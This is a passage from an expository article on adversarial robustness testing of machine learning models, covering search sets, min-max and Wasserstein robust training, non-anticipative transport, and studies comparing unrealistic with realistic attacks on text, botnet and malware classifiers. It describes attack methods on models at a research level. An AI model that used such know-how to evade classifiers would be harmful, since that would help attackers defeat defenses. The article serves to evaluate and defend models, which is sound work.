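# Restricting adversarial search to causally plausible scenarios in AI robustness evaluation

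## Worst-case testing and the set of allowed changes

Adversarial robustness evaluation tests an AI system by searching for the inputs or situations in which it performs worst. The tester changes cases that the system handles well and looks for the change that reduces its performance the most. Each change is called a perturbation, and the perturbations a test allows form its search set. The searcher, usually an optimization program but possibly a person, is called the adversary. Restricting the search to causally plausible scenarios means leaving out changes that could not happen in the world, such as those that would require knowledge of the future. It is hard to decide how much to leave out, because an unrestricted search finds failures that nobody will ever encounter, while a search limited to what the tester thinks possible may miss failures that people do encounter.

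Evaluators search for failures, rather than trying typical inputs at random, because some failures are very rare. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) compares a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching that failure, so the two systems will almost certainly look the same. An adversary who aims for the failure is much more likely to distinguish them. If a powerful adversary tries hard and finds no failure, that is strong evidence that the system will not fail by chance.

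### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model err. Most research on defenses uses a narrower definition, which Carlini and colleagues write as a distance limit. An altered input x′ counts only if it lies within some small distance ε of a natural input x and the model misclassifies it. For images, ε often caps how much the value of any single pixel may change. Researchers assume that such a small change doesn't affect the correct answer. A photograph of a cat with slightly brighter pixels still shows a cat, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake.

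Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that few real attackers have to keep their changes imperceptible. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match, for example, needs to get past an automatic copyright filter, but viewers will put up with cropping, a thick border or a re-filmed television screen. Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input an attacker designed to cause an error, however large the change. They sort attackers by the inputs each may submit. The most restricted attacker receives an ordinary input and may alter it only in ways that no human could detect. A second may make visible changes as long as the content survives, as with the boxing match. A third may submit anything that looks genuine to a human, and a fourth anything that carries a required payload, such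 as malware that still works. The last faces no constraints.

Evaluators must limit what the adversary can change, because an unrestricted adversary could alter the model's weights or replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. They therefore state a threat model, a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-distance threat model is highly limited and does not match real threats well. They defend it as precise enough to support careful work, and add that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. That inference assumes that a real attacker can make the same small changes. This is often a fair assumption for pixels, but it is much less safe when the attacker has to submit a working program and cannot set each number in the model's input separately.

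### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defense into a single formula. With the perturbation written as z, it reads:

min over θ of E [ max over z in S of L(θ, x + z, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input and y for its correct answer. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. E is the average over the data, and S is the search set.

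For each input, the attack finds the perturbation in S that gives the highest loss, which is the inner maximum in the formula. Averaging these losses over inputs gives the worst-case loss of a fixed model, a common measure in robustness tests. Adversarial training is the outer minimization, which adjusts the model's parameters to make that average as small as possible.

In practice, a program can only approximate the inner maximum. The standard method, projected gradient descent, computes how small changes in the input affect the loss, then takes a step that increases the loss. If the step leaves S, the program moves the input back to the nearest allowed point, then repeats the process. Training updates the parameters using the resulting inputs.

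Mądry and colleagues stress that if the loss is small for every perturbation in S, no allowed attack will fool the model. This guarantee does not cover perturbations outside S, and the formula does not specify how to choose S. They capped the change to each pixel and suggested richer notions of similarity as a direction for later research.

### Worst cases over distributions

Often the thing that shifts between test and deployment is the mix of cases. Individual inputs may look much as they did before, but the hard ones become more common. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) handles this by letting the adversary choose a whole probability distribution. With P for the observed distribution and Q for a candidate replacement, the objective is:

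min over θ of [ max over Q within distance δ of P of E_Q L(θ, x, y) ]

E_Q is the average under Q. The ambiguity set is the set of distributions the adversary can choose from, here a ball of radius δ around P. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) recount in their survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, that early work used sets of all distributions satisfying a few conditions on moments such as the mean and variance. Very different distributions can have the same moments, so these sets always included some implausible distributions that ample historical data could have ruled out. Researchers began using balls around the observed distribution partly to fix this.

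Defining a ball of distributions requires a distance between them, and the usual one comes from optimal transport theory. Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as piles of sand. A coupling, or transport plan, specifies how much sand to move from each origin to each destination to turn one pile into the other. Formally, it is a joint distribution whose marginals are the two distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the sand moves under the plan that minimizes that average.

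Take a lending model that sees applicants with debts of either 2 or 6, in thousands of dollars, half of them at each level. In a new distribution 30% have debts of 2 and 70% have debts of 6. Moving an applicant from one level to the other costs 4, the size of the change. Many plans lead from the old distribution to the new one, among them these:

| Plan | 2 stays at 2 | 2 moves to 6 | 6 moves to 2 | 6 stays at 6 | Average cost |
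|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move as little as possible | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| Ignore the starting point | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| Move as much as possible | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3.2 |

In every row, half the applicants start at each level and 70% end at 6. The optimal transport plan moves 20% of the applicants by 4, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

Suppose the model is always right about debts of 2 and always wrong about debts of 6. Its observed error rate is 50%. If debts can take only these two values, the shift above is the largest that an adversary with radius δ = 0.8 can make, so the worst-case error rate is 70%. Halving the radius lowers it to 60%.

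Kuhn and colleagues define one of these distances for each exponent p of at least 1, by raising the length of every move to the power p, averaging, and taking the p-th root. The example used p = 1. As p grows, the longest moves count for more, and in the limit only the longest one matters, so δ becomes a cap on how far each input can move. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, point out that in this limit the distributional problem becomes the pointwise problem of Mądry and colleagues. For finite p the adversary is stronger, because it can move inputs that the model nearly gets wrong a short distance and use the rest of δ to move others farther. In the lending example, a cap of 0.8 per applicant prevents anyone from moving from 2 to 6, so the worst-case error rate stays at 50%.

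Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, had already connected adversarial training to Wasserstein balls. They replaced the hard limit with a penalty, so the adversary can move the data any distance but is penalized more for moving it further. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, also use a penalty, and say that in Wasserstein DRO generally, the geometry of the distance encodes which shifts are plausible and the radius controls their size. If so, the ordinary distance encodes little about plausibility, because it depends only on how far the numbers move, not on when they became known or what caused them.

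### Information at step t, and causal models

Many systems receive their data in sequence. A power grid controller, for example, reads demand hour by hour, so at noon it has only the readings up to that point. At step t, the available information is the values observed so far, x₁ to x_t. An ordinary transport plan matches one complete sequence to another, so it may raise the noon reading only on days when demand will collapse in the evening. A meter fault could not do this, nor could a saboteur without a forecast. Plans that use only the information available at each step are called non-anticipative.

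Order in time does not settle how variables depend on one another. A structural causal model (SCM) adds this. It consists of a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and an equation that gives each variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, illustrate their method with two variables, age A and education E:

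A = U_A

E = αA + U_E

Zero is the average. The noise terms U_A and U_E are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and α measures how strongly education depends on age. U_E represents everything else that affects a person's education.

Suppose α = 0.5 and a person has A = 1 and U_E = 0.2, so their education is 0.7. If an adversary raises age to 2 and U_E stays the same, education must rise to 1.2. A search that treats the two columns as independent may leave it at 0.7. The resulting record is still possible under the equations, but it describes a different person, with U_E = −0.3. An SCM thus determines which variables change together and how unusual the noise must be to produce a given record, as well as which records are possible. Age −2 with education 3 would need U_E = 4, a value that a standard normal variable exceeds about three times in 100,000. If the noise had a hard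 upper limit of 3, that record would be impossible. Some transport distances incorporate only the causal graph, while others also incorporate the equations.

### False alarms and blind spots

Let D be the set of perturbations that could occur in deployment. S seldom matches D exactly, so the search can produce false alarms (failures in S but outside D) and leave blind spots (failures in D but outside S).

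A single test can easily produce both false alarms and blind spots. Suppose a test of a lending model lets every number in an application move independently by up to 10%. The search may then raise the amounts of an applicant's two loans while lowering the stated total. A failure on that record is a false alarm, since no real application adds up that way (unless clerks mistype totals, in which case the record belongs in D). The 10% limit also excludes an applicant who loses a job and, with it, half of the household income. If the model misjudges that applicant, the test has a blind spot. False alarms are easier to notice because each one produces a record that someone can inspect and reject, while a blind spot does not appear in the results.

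Shrinking S can lower the worst-case loss or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. Suppose S contains three perturbations with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so the worst case is 0.9. Removing the last perturbation lowers it to 0.5, while removing either of the others changes nothing. The same holds for sets of distributions. Bai and colleagues note that a network's accuracy under attack falls as the radius grows, so a smaller ball makes the model look more robust. This is true of the exact maximum, which Carlini and colleagues observe is usually computationally infeasible to find. A program with a fixed computing budget may well find a worse failure in a small set than it found in a large one, even though the true worst case over the small set is no higher.

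A better score may thus mean a sturdier model or just a narrower test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail. Evaluators often compare systems by the share of attack goals that succeed. The paper argues that these figures support a comparison when they are valid measurements of comparable quantities, which depends on the threat model and on what counts as success. Its analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Comparing robustness scores from different search sets has the same problem. The narrower test may be the better one if everything it dropped lay outside D, but the scores alone can't show whether it did.

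### Grounds for excluding a perturbation

A tester may leave out a perturbation because it is impossible, because it needs information the adversary lacks, or because it is merely improbable. The risks of leaving it out are quite different in each case.

Impossible perturbations break a rule that always holds in deployment. Examples include a total that differs from the sum of its parts and a "malicious program" that no longer runs. Excluding these perturbations removes false alarms and cannot create a blind spot if the rule truly has no exceptions, but most of the danger comes from wrongly assuming that it has none.

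When the objection concerns information, the altered situation may be possible, but the adversary cannot know when to choose it. For example, evening demand does sometimes collapse after a high reading at noon, but an adversary without foresight cannot arrange for the high readings to fall on just those days. Carlini and colleagues warn against assuming that an attacker does not know how a defense works. They accept only limited secrets, such as a key, that the defender can easily replace and that an attacker cannot extract by querying the system. Tomorrow's demand differs from such secrets because nobody knows it yet. Even so, an attacker may have a good forecast, and will certainly know any later moves of their own.

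Improbable perturbations remain in D. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks, and a tester who discards everything below some probability in effect gives up part of the first. A system that makes a million decisions a day will meet a one-in-a-billion failure about once every three years. The probabilities also assume that nobody is trying to make the system fail. As Gilmer and colleagues note, an attacker's procedure defines its own distribution over inputs, and an input that almost never occurs by accident may occur every day once somebody profits from it. If the system fails on an improbable perturbation, a test that leaves it out will miss that failure, so the tester needs to show that the failure is too rare or does too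 little harm to matter.

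## What implausible attacks cost in testing and training

Testers of image classifiers still have to judge plausibility when they cap the change to each pixel, because a change within the cap can alter what the picture shows. When it does, the test may count a correct answer as an error, and training against the same set of allowed changes can teach a model to ignore differences that matter. Implausible attacks can also be useful in training. In one security application, training on impossible examples completely protected a model against the realistic attack researchers tried.

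### When a small change alters the right answer

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) describes two opposite errors. A model is too sensitive if it changes its answer when the content of the picture stays the same, which is the error most robustness tests look for. It is too invariant if it keeps its answer when the content changes. In one of the paper's examples, altering 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and an overly invariant model still calls it a 3.

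They argue that a single cap on distance cannot prevent both errors. Write O(x) for the label that people would give a picture x, and ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that turns it into a recognizable picture of something else:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is a valid label other than O(x) }

Suppose ε* is 5 for a photograph of a small bird, because a change of size 5 can paint a fruit over it. Faint noise across the whole picture may have size 8 and leave the bird clearly recognizable. A test with a cap of 4 excludes that noise, so it would miss the model's failure on it. A cap of 8 includes the noise, but to pass the test the model must then also answer "bird" for the picture of the fruit. In a real example from Tramèr and colleagues, a change of size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

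A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always put pictures of the same thing closer together than pictures of different things. Anyone who had such a measure could also label a new picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest known one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, so testers cannot expect to have it in advance.

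The researchers tested the argument on MNIST because it was the only image task on which models could withstand large perturbations. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched pictures of other digits, shifted and rotated them slightly, and picked the one closest to the original. The difference between the two pictures guided the perturbation. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people each labeled 100 digits, half of them unaltered, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on the same new digit.

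| Permitted change | Made by | Attacks that changed the digit for people |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| A few pixels, by any amount | program | 55% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | program | 21% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | program | 37% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | hand | 88% |

The gap between 37% and 88% in the last two rows shows how much an automatic search can underestimate the problem. A person who understands digits can find label-changing perturbations that the search misses.

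The developers of one model they attacked had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel would change the model's output from the original label. The proof is correct, but changes within that limit can make an image look like a different digit, so that the original label no longer fits. On the program's 100 altered digits, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human raters on only 63%. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with them on 12%, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

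Models that did better under ordinary attacks were often worse at recognizing when an image had changed into a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues tested models on the program's altered images that people read as a new digit, with changes capped at 0.4. An undefended network gave the new answer 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, a defense with a reported accuracy of 60% under ordinary attacks at that cap, gave it 8% of the time. Even models adversarially trained with caps below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network.

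### Attacked photographs that people also misread

A cap of 0.4 is large compared with the usual limit on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, where testers usually let each pixel change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 0.03. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) investigated why the best models scored close to 100% on unaltered images but only a little above 70% under attacks within the 8/255 limit.

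Part of the answer could have been a shortage of data and computing power. The team therefore trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted formulas for the loss under attack. For training images as good as real ones, one of these reads:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants that the team estimated from its training runs. Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms but don't change E. The team used E to predict that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Even reaching the human level would have taken about 10³⁰ computing operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

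The researchers' best model set a record of 73.71% accuracy on the 10,000 attacked test images, misclassifying 2,629. To see what the attacks had done to those pictures, three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that could also read images, labeled them. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

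By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong label, because the attack had produced a clear picture of something else. In the others, the original object had become hard to make out. People also mislabeled some of the unattacked originals, but they were 25% less accurate on the attacked versions.

The ordinary score had counted all 727 as failures of the model. They are false alarms, since "dog" is not a wrong answer for a picture that now shows a dog. Removing them raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%, assuming they would correctly classify every image that the model got right. The pixel cap had therefore made the model look weaker than it is, but the other 1,902 failures, or 72% of the total, remain.

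Only three members of a research team reviewed the images, and they examined only those that the model had got wrong. If an attack turned a horse into a dog and the model still answered "horse", the benchmark counted the answer as correct and nobody looked at the picture. Tramèr and colleagues set out to produce errors of this kind on MNIST. The corrected score of 79.49% may therefore be too high, because the correction removed false alarms without being able to add the failures that the benchmark had missed.

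### Image robustness in 2026

Scores on these tests have moved little since. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same set of attack programs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models on it and found none newer than 2024. The best score on CIFAR-10 was 75.28%, less than two points above Bartoldson and colleagues' model. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the best was 62.12% with a cap half as large. The attack programs treat the original label as correct, so some of the remaining failures probably also involve invalid images.

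Invalid images account for only part of the gap between models and people. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still judge neural networks far less robust than human vision. For each of 18 networks of varying robustness, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network assigned the image to a class with more than 90% confidence. Almost all of the resulting images still looked like noise to people. Only the most robust networks produced a few recognizable animals.

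Such noise is worth studying even though nobody is likely to submit it to a classifier in earnest, because it may help explain why networks fail under attack. Salvatore and colleagues measured how many independent directions the confidently labeled images varied in. The number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, about 250 for the most robust networks, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Their explanation is that when the images a network calls "cat" fill nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog is close to one of them, so a small perturbation can move the dog picture to it. Across the 18 networks, those with lower numbers withstood attacks better. This is a correlation, supported by a simplified geometric model, so it doesn't prove that the larger number of directions causes the failures.

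Robust models also still categorize images differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, 2026) tested seventeen models from RobustBench on images designed to make pairs of other models disagree. The models matched participants' answers 67.3% of the time on average, while participants matched one another 81.3% of the time. A high robustness score under a cap on pixel changes is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to categorize images as people do.

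### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. Papers on robust models seldom report how much less, because they compare their models with earlier robust ones. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one. Where accuracy figures existed for exactly the same architecture, robust training lowered accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points on average, depending on the test. The loss was smallest on the test with the weakest perturbations, as one would expect if wider search sets reduce accuracy more. But the tests also differ in their images and distance measures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search set's width.

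A small example shows how the width of the adversary's range alone can cause a loss. Suppose a lending model uses only the share of income each applicant spends on debt. Applicants at 40%, who make up 70% of the total, always repay, and applicants at 50% always default. The adversary may move the share up or down by a fixed number of percentage points, and training picks the model with the best worst-case accuracy.

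| Largest change | 40% group can reach | 50% group can reach | Best worst-case accuracy | Ordinary accuracy possible for that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 36–44 | 46–54 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 points | 34–46 | 44–56 | 70% | 100% |
| 12 points | 28–52 | 38–62 | 70% | 70% |

With a limit of 6 points, the two ranges overlap, so no model can protect both groups. A model can protect the larger group by approving everyone up to 46%, and it still classifies unaltered applicants correctly. With a limit of 12 points, protecting the larger group means approving everyone up to 52%, including all the real applicants at 50%, who default.

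Whether a limit of 12 points is too wide depends on what the change represents. If an applicant's debts actually grow from 40% to 52% of income, the correct decision changes too. A search that counts the new decision as an error is then too wide, and training against it reduces accuracy to meet a mistaken requirement. If applicants can misstate their debts by 12 points, the false figure doesn't change whether they repay, so the perturbation belongs in the search set. Accuracy then falls because the model has been relying on a number that applicants can falsify. A tester can't distinguish these cases from the drop in accuracy alone and has to ask whether the perturbation changes the correct answer.

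Better architectures and training have removed some of the accuracy loss on images. Robust ImageNet models averaged 62.56% accuracy on ordinary photographs in 2019 and 77.35% in 2024. By Bunzel's figures, their gap to the best ordinary model shrank from 25 points to about 14. The leaderboard's caps stayed the same over this period, so the search set did not narrow, and excessive width cannot have made that part of the loss unavoidable.

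Nor does an over-wide search always reduce ordinary accuracy. All the MNIST models that Tramèr and colleagues tested, including those that did worst on the label-changing digits, classified 99% of ordinary digits correctly. Training can hide the damage in this way if the dataset is tidier than the world. They illustrate this with an artificial task, simplified here to two features. Each case has a true label z, either +1 or −1, and the features are:

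x₁ = z/2

x₂ = z or −z, at random

Only x₁ defines the correct answer, z. Suppose that x₂ matches z just 50.5% of the time in the world at large, so it is almost useless. Suppose also that whoever assembled the dataset removed unusual cases, so x₂ matches z 99% of the time there. An adversary who may change each feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁, which is only 0.5 from zero, but not the sign of x₂. Adversarial training therefore favors a model that uses only x₂. That model is 99% accurate on the dataset, with or without an attack, but only 50.5% accurate elsewhere.

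MNIST seems to contain features like x₂. The number of bright pixels is presumably weak evidence of whether handwriting shows an 8, but it predicts 8s fairly well in that dataset, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during training to make such accidental regularities less useful. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended model.

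### Hardening with examples that could never occur

A photograph with altered pixels is still a picture, but an altered description of malware may not match any working program. Producing realistic attacks takes far more time and engineering than altering descriptions, so defenders would save a lot of work if training on impossible examples worked as well.

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on unrealistic adversarial examples protects models against realistic attacks. Using seven datasets from three fields, they trained one copy of each model on unrealistic examples and another on the same number of realistic ones, then attacked both with realistic examples. They call training on either kind of example "hardening".

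| | Text | Botnet traffic | Windows malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | film reviews, offensive tweets, news | traffic from the botnets Neris, Rbot and Virut | 17,584 harmless and malicious programs |
| Model | DistilBERT, a small language model | neural network | random forest, a large set of decision trees |
| Unrealistic attacks | DeepWordBug | projected gradient descent | projected gradient descent; MoEvA2, with and without constraints |
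| Realistic attacks | TextFooler, PWWS | FENCE | AIMED |

DeepWordBug replaces characters, for example turning "poorly" into "pKorly". TextFooler and PWWS replace whole words with synonyms. A proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples and 7.31% of TextFooler's.

The second model uses summaries of network activity to detect traffic from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. FENCE changes those summaries while preserving the relationships between their entries, such as that between the number of packets and the number of bytes. Projected gradient descent, the standard method for altering pixels, does not account for these relationships, and none of the examples it produced satisfied them.

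AIMED applies up to ten changes to a malware file, runs the modified file in an isolated environment to check that it still works, and breeds new variants from those that do. MoEvA2 also breeds variants, but it alters only the numbers that describe a program. In its constrained version, all its examples satisfied written rules about those numbers, but there is no guarantee that a real program matches the examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore class it as unrealistic.

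For malware, the realistic attack, AIMED, took 45.3 seconds per example, 22,650 times as long as the 0.002 seconds for the unrealistic attack, projected gradient descent. At those speeds, generating the 1,500 examples used for hardening takes about 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with projected gradient descent. The realistic attack was 7.9 times slower for botnet traffic and 3.8 to 4.7 times slower for text. Some unrealistic examples also took a long time to generate, with MoEvA2 needing 36 seconds for each.

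The main results are the shares of realistic attack examples that each model classified correctly:

| Dataset | Realistic attack in the test | No hardening | Unrealistic hardening | Realistic hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
| Neris | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
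| Rbot | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 75.4–76.8% | 95.2% |

The text results give the fairest comparison because the realistic hardening used TextFooler and the test used PWWS, so neither model had trained on the attack it faced. Against PWWS, training on misspelled words produced between a third and a little over half of the improvement that training on synonyms did. When the test used TextFooler instead, it produced at most about a third.

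Botnet models hardened with unrealistic examples resisted attack as well as those hardened with realistic ones, and they lost less ordinary performance. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured ordinary performance with a score on which 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. On Virut traffic, the original model scored 79.96, the model hardened with unrealistic examples scored 78.75, and the model hardened with realistic examples scored 71.91. The pattern was the same on the other two datasets. But the hardened botnet models were tested only against FENCE, so their perfect scores against it can't be extended to other realistic attacks.

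For malware, none of the unrealistic methods helped. The failure of the constrained version of MoEvA2 shows that obeying the known rules of a domain is not enough to make an example useful. This version mostly altered figures for how often each byte value occurs in a file, probably because the rules for those were easy to satisfy. AIMED altered these figures too, but unlike MoEvA2, it also changed the system functions that a program imports.

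### Direction and size of the perturbations

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences mainly by comparing where the two kinds of attack move an example. The first measure is cosine similarity, which compares directions. It is 1 if both attacks push an example the same way and 0 if their directions are at right angles. The second, which they call aggressiveness, measures size:

aggressiveness = distance from the original to the attacked example ÷ distance from the original to the nearest real example of the target class

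For malware, the target class is harmless programs. A value of 1 means that the attack moved the file as far as the nearest harmless program that the model recognizes. In their conference slides, Dyrmishi and colleagues averaged both measures for each field:

| | Text | Botnet | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of direction | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Size of realistic perturbations relative to unrealistic ones | 1.04 | 3.24 | 2,817 |
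| Protection from unrealistic hardening | partial | complete | none |

Malware stands out on both measures, because the unrealistic searches changed files in different directions from realistic attacks and by much smaller amounts. They included impossible programs but missed the large changes that real attackers can make, so training mostly taught the model about files unlike those it would face in real attacks.

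The figure of 2,817 may be misleading. The paper reports that AIMED's aggressiveness has a mean of 42.26 and a standard deviation of 0, while MoEvA2's has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 629.34. A few thousand non-negative values with a mean of 0.02 cannot have a standard deviation that large, so the two standard deviations look swapped. If they are, a few extremely large changes may account for most of AIMED's average.

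Direction and size do not explain why hardening worked better for botnets than for text. The directions matched about equally well in both fields, and the sizes matched better for text, where protection was only partial. Two other observations in the paper are consistent with this difference. In the botnet data, both attacks made their largest change to the volume of data sent through port 443, which encrypted web traffic normally uses, so a model that stops relying on that number is protected against both. Text has no such single weak point. TextFooler's examples were spread widely along the boundary between positive and negative reviews, while DeepWordBug's lay in a few dense clusters, so hardening against the clusters left much of the boundary exposed.

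Quadrupling the number of unrealistic examples brought text models no closer to the robustness that TextFooler hardening had reached, and it did not change the malware model's robustness. For text, this made the computing times nearly equal, since TextFooler takes 4.7 times as long per example. The times remained far apart for malware, because projected gradient descent could have produced thousands of examples in the time AIMED needed for each. The paper nevertheless concludes that unrealistic examples that do not help in small numbers never will. The wording in the slides, "probably never", fits the evidence better.

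The study also used a different model and hardening method in each field, so the outcomes may have differed for reasons other than the nature of the data. In the malware test, for instance, projected gradient descent could not attack the random forest directly, so the study used it on a neural network instead, which may have made the resulting examples less useful. In a later blog post, *From Testing to Defenses* (2025), Dyrmishi acknowledges that the results may not carry over to other architectures, hardening methods or features, and cites work by Bostani and colleagues on malware classifiers as an example of a broader experiment.

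The post also recommends collecting even a small set of realistic attacks and using it to guide faster attacks toward the weaknesses that matter. The 2023 paper had sketched how this might work, by rewarding the faster search for matching the direction and size of known realistic examples. Defenders would then need to run fewer slow attacks, but somebody would still have to produce the first realistic ones, and the faster search would miss any weaknesses that those had missed.

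## Barring the adversary from using the future

To reject a malware file that no longer runs, a tester needs to examine only that file. A perturbation that depends on future values is harder to detect, because each perturbed sequence may be possible on its own. Adapted transport rules out such perturbations by letting the change at step t depend on the original values up to step t, but not on later ones.

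Gao, Arora and Huang (2022), in *Data-driven Multistage Distributionally Robust Linear Optimization with Nested Distance*, illustrate this with a small numerical example, which electricity prices can make concrete. Suppose a program reads the price in the morning, at noon and in the evening, in cents above or below the usual level. An adversary changes the noon and evening prices by 0.1:

| Share of days | Original prices | Perturbed prices |
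|---|---|---|
| 50% | (0, 0, 1) | (0, −0.1, 1.1) |
| 50% | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0.1, −1.1) |

Although no perturbed day looks strange on its own, the adversary lowered the noon price only on days when the evening price was going to be high. All the original days looked the same at noon, so the adversary must have used the future evening price to choose which days to change.

Gao and colleagues argue that a real error at step t in such data can depend on the past but not on the future, because it may come from a bad measurement at that step or from earlier errors that carry forward.

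### Non-anticipative couplings

Write X₁, …, X_T for the original values and Y₁, …, Y_T for the perturbed ones. A coupling is non-anticipative from X to Y if, for every step t and every set A of possible values:

P(Y₁, …, Y_t in A | X₁, …, X_T) = P(Y₁, …, Y_t in A | X₁, …, X_t)

The left side is the probability given the whole original sequence, and the right side is the probability given only the sequence up to step t. When the two are equal, the later original values add no information about the perturbed values so far. Equivalently, Y₁, …, Y_t and the future of X are conditionally independent given X₁, …, X_t.

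Backhoff, Beiglböck and colleagues (2016), in *Causal transport in discrete time and applications*, give an equivalent form that describes how an adversary could carry out the perturbation:

Y_t = F_t(X₁, …, X_t, U_t)

F_t is any rule, and U_t is a random number that is independent of the original sequence. The random numbers for different steps may depend on one another, so an adversary can toss a coin in the morning and use the result at noon and in the evening. This lets adversaries plan their own moves without foreseeing the original prices.

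A two-sided coupling also meets the same condition with X and Y exchanged. Given the perturbed values so far, the original values so far must be independent of the later perturbed ones. The adapted Wasserstein distance is the least cost of a two-sided coupling:

AW_p(P, Q) = min over two-sided couplings of ( E [ |X₁ − Y₁|^p + … + |X_T − Y_T|^p ] )^(1/p)

For p = 1, this is the average total change along a sequence. The ordinary Wasserstein distance has the same formula but takes the minimum over all couplings, so it is never larger than the adapted distance. An adapted ball therefore lies inside the ordinary ball of the same radius.

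Mathematicians usually call one-sided couplings "causal" and two-sided ones "bicausal". Lassalle (2013), in *Causal transference plans and their Monge-Kantorovich problems*, took the name from adapted processes, which some mathematicians also call causal. The name has little to do with cause and effect. Backhoff and colleagues point out that even a coupling that pairs the sequences completely at random counts as causal.

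The distance comes from operations research, where planners replace a complicated random process with a small tree of scenarios and need the best decisions to stay nearly the same. *Version-independence and nested distributions in multistage stochastic optimization* (Pflug, 2009) introduced nested distributions, which describe both the values of a process and what each stage reveals about later ones. *A distance for multistage stochastic optimization models* (Pflug and Pichler, 2012) developed the distance between them and named it the nested distance. Lassalle's work came from the theory of random processes in continuous time, and Backhoff and colleagues connected it to the work on nested distance. They trace the constraint to a 1971 result by Yamada and Watanabe on stochastic differential equations.

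Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to trading strategies in *Adapted Wasserstein Distances and Stability in Mathematical Finance*. They describe the usual transport condition as natural for moving mass, but say it "almost seems like cheating" to let a map use the second original value to set the first perturbed one.

### The two distances in the price example

There are four ways to pair an original day with a perturbed one. With p = 1, the cost of each pair is the sum of the changes at noon and in the evening:

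| Original | Perturbed | Change at noon | Change in the evening | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, −0.1, 1.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.1, −1.1) | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
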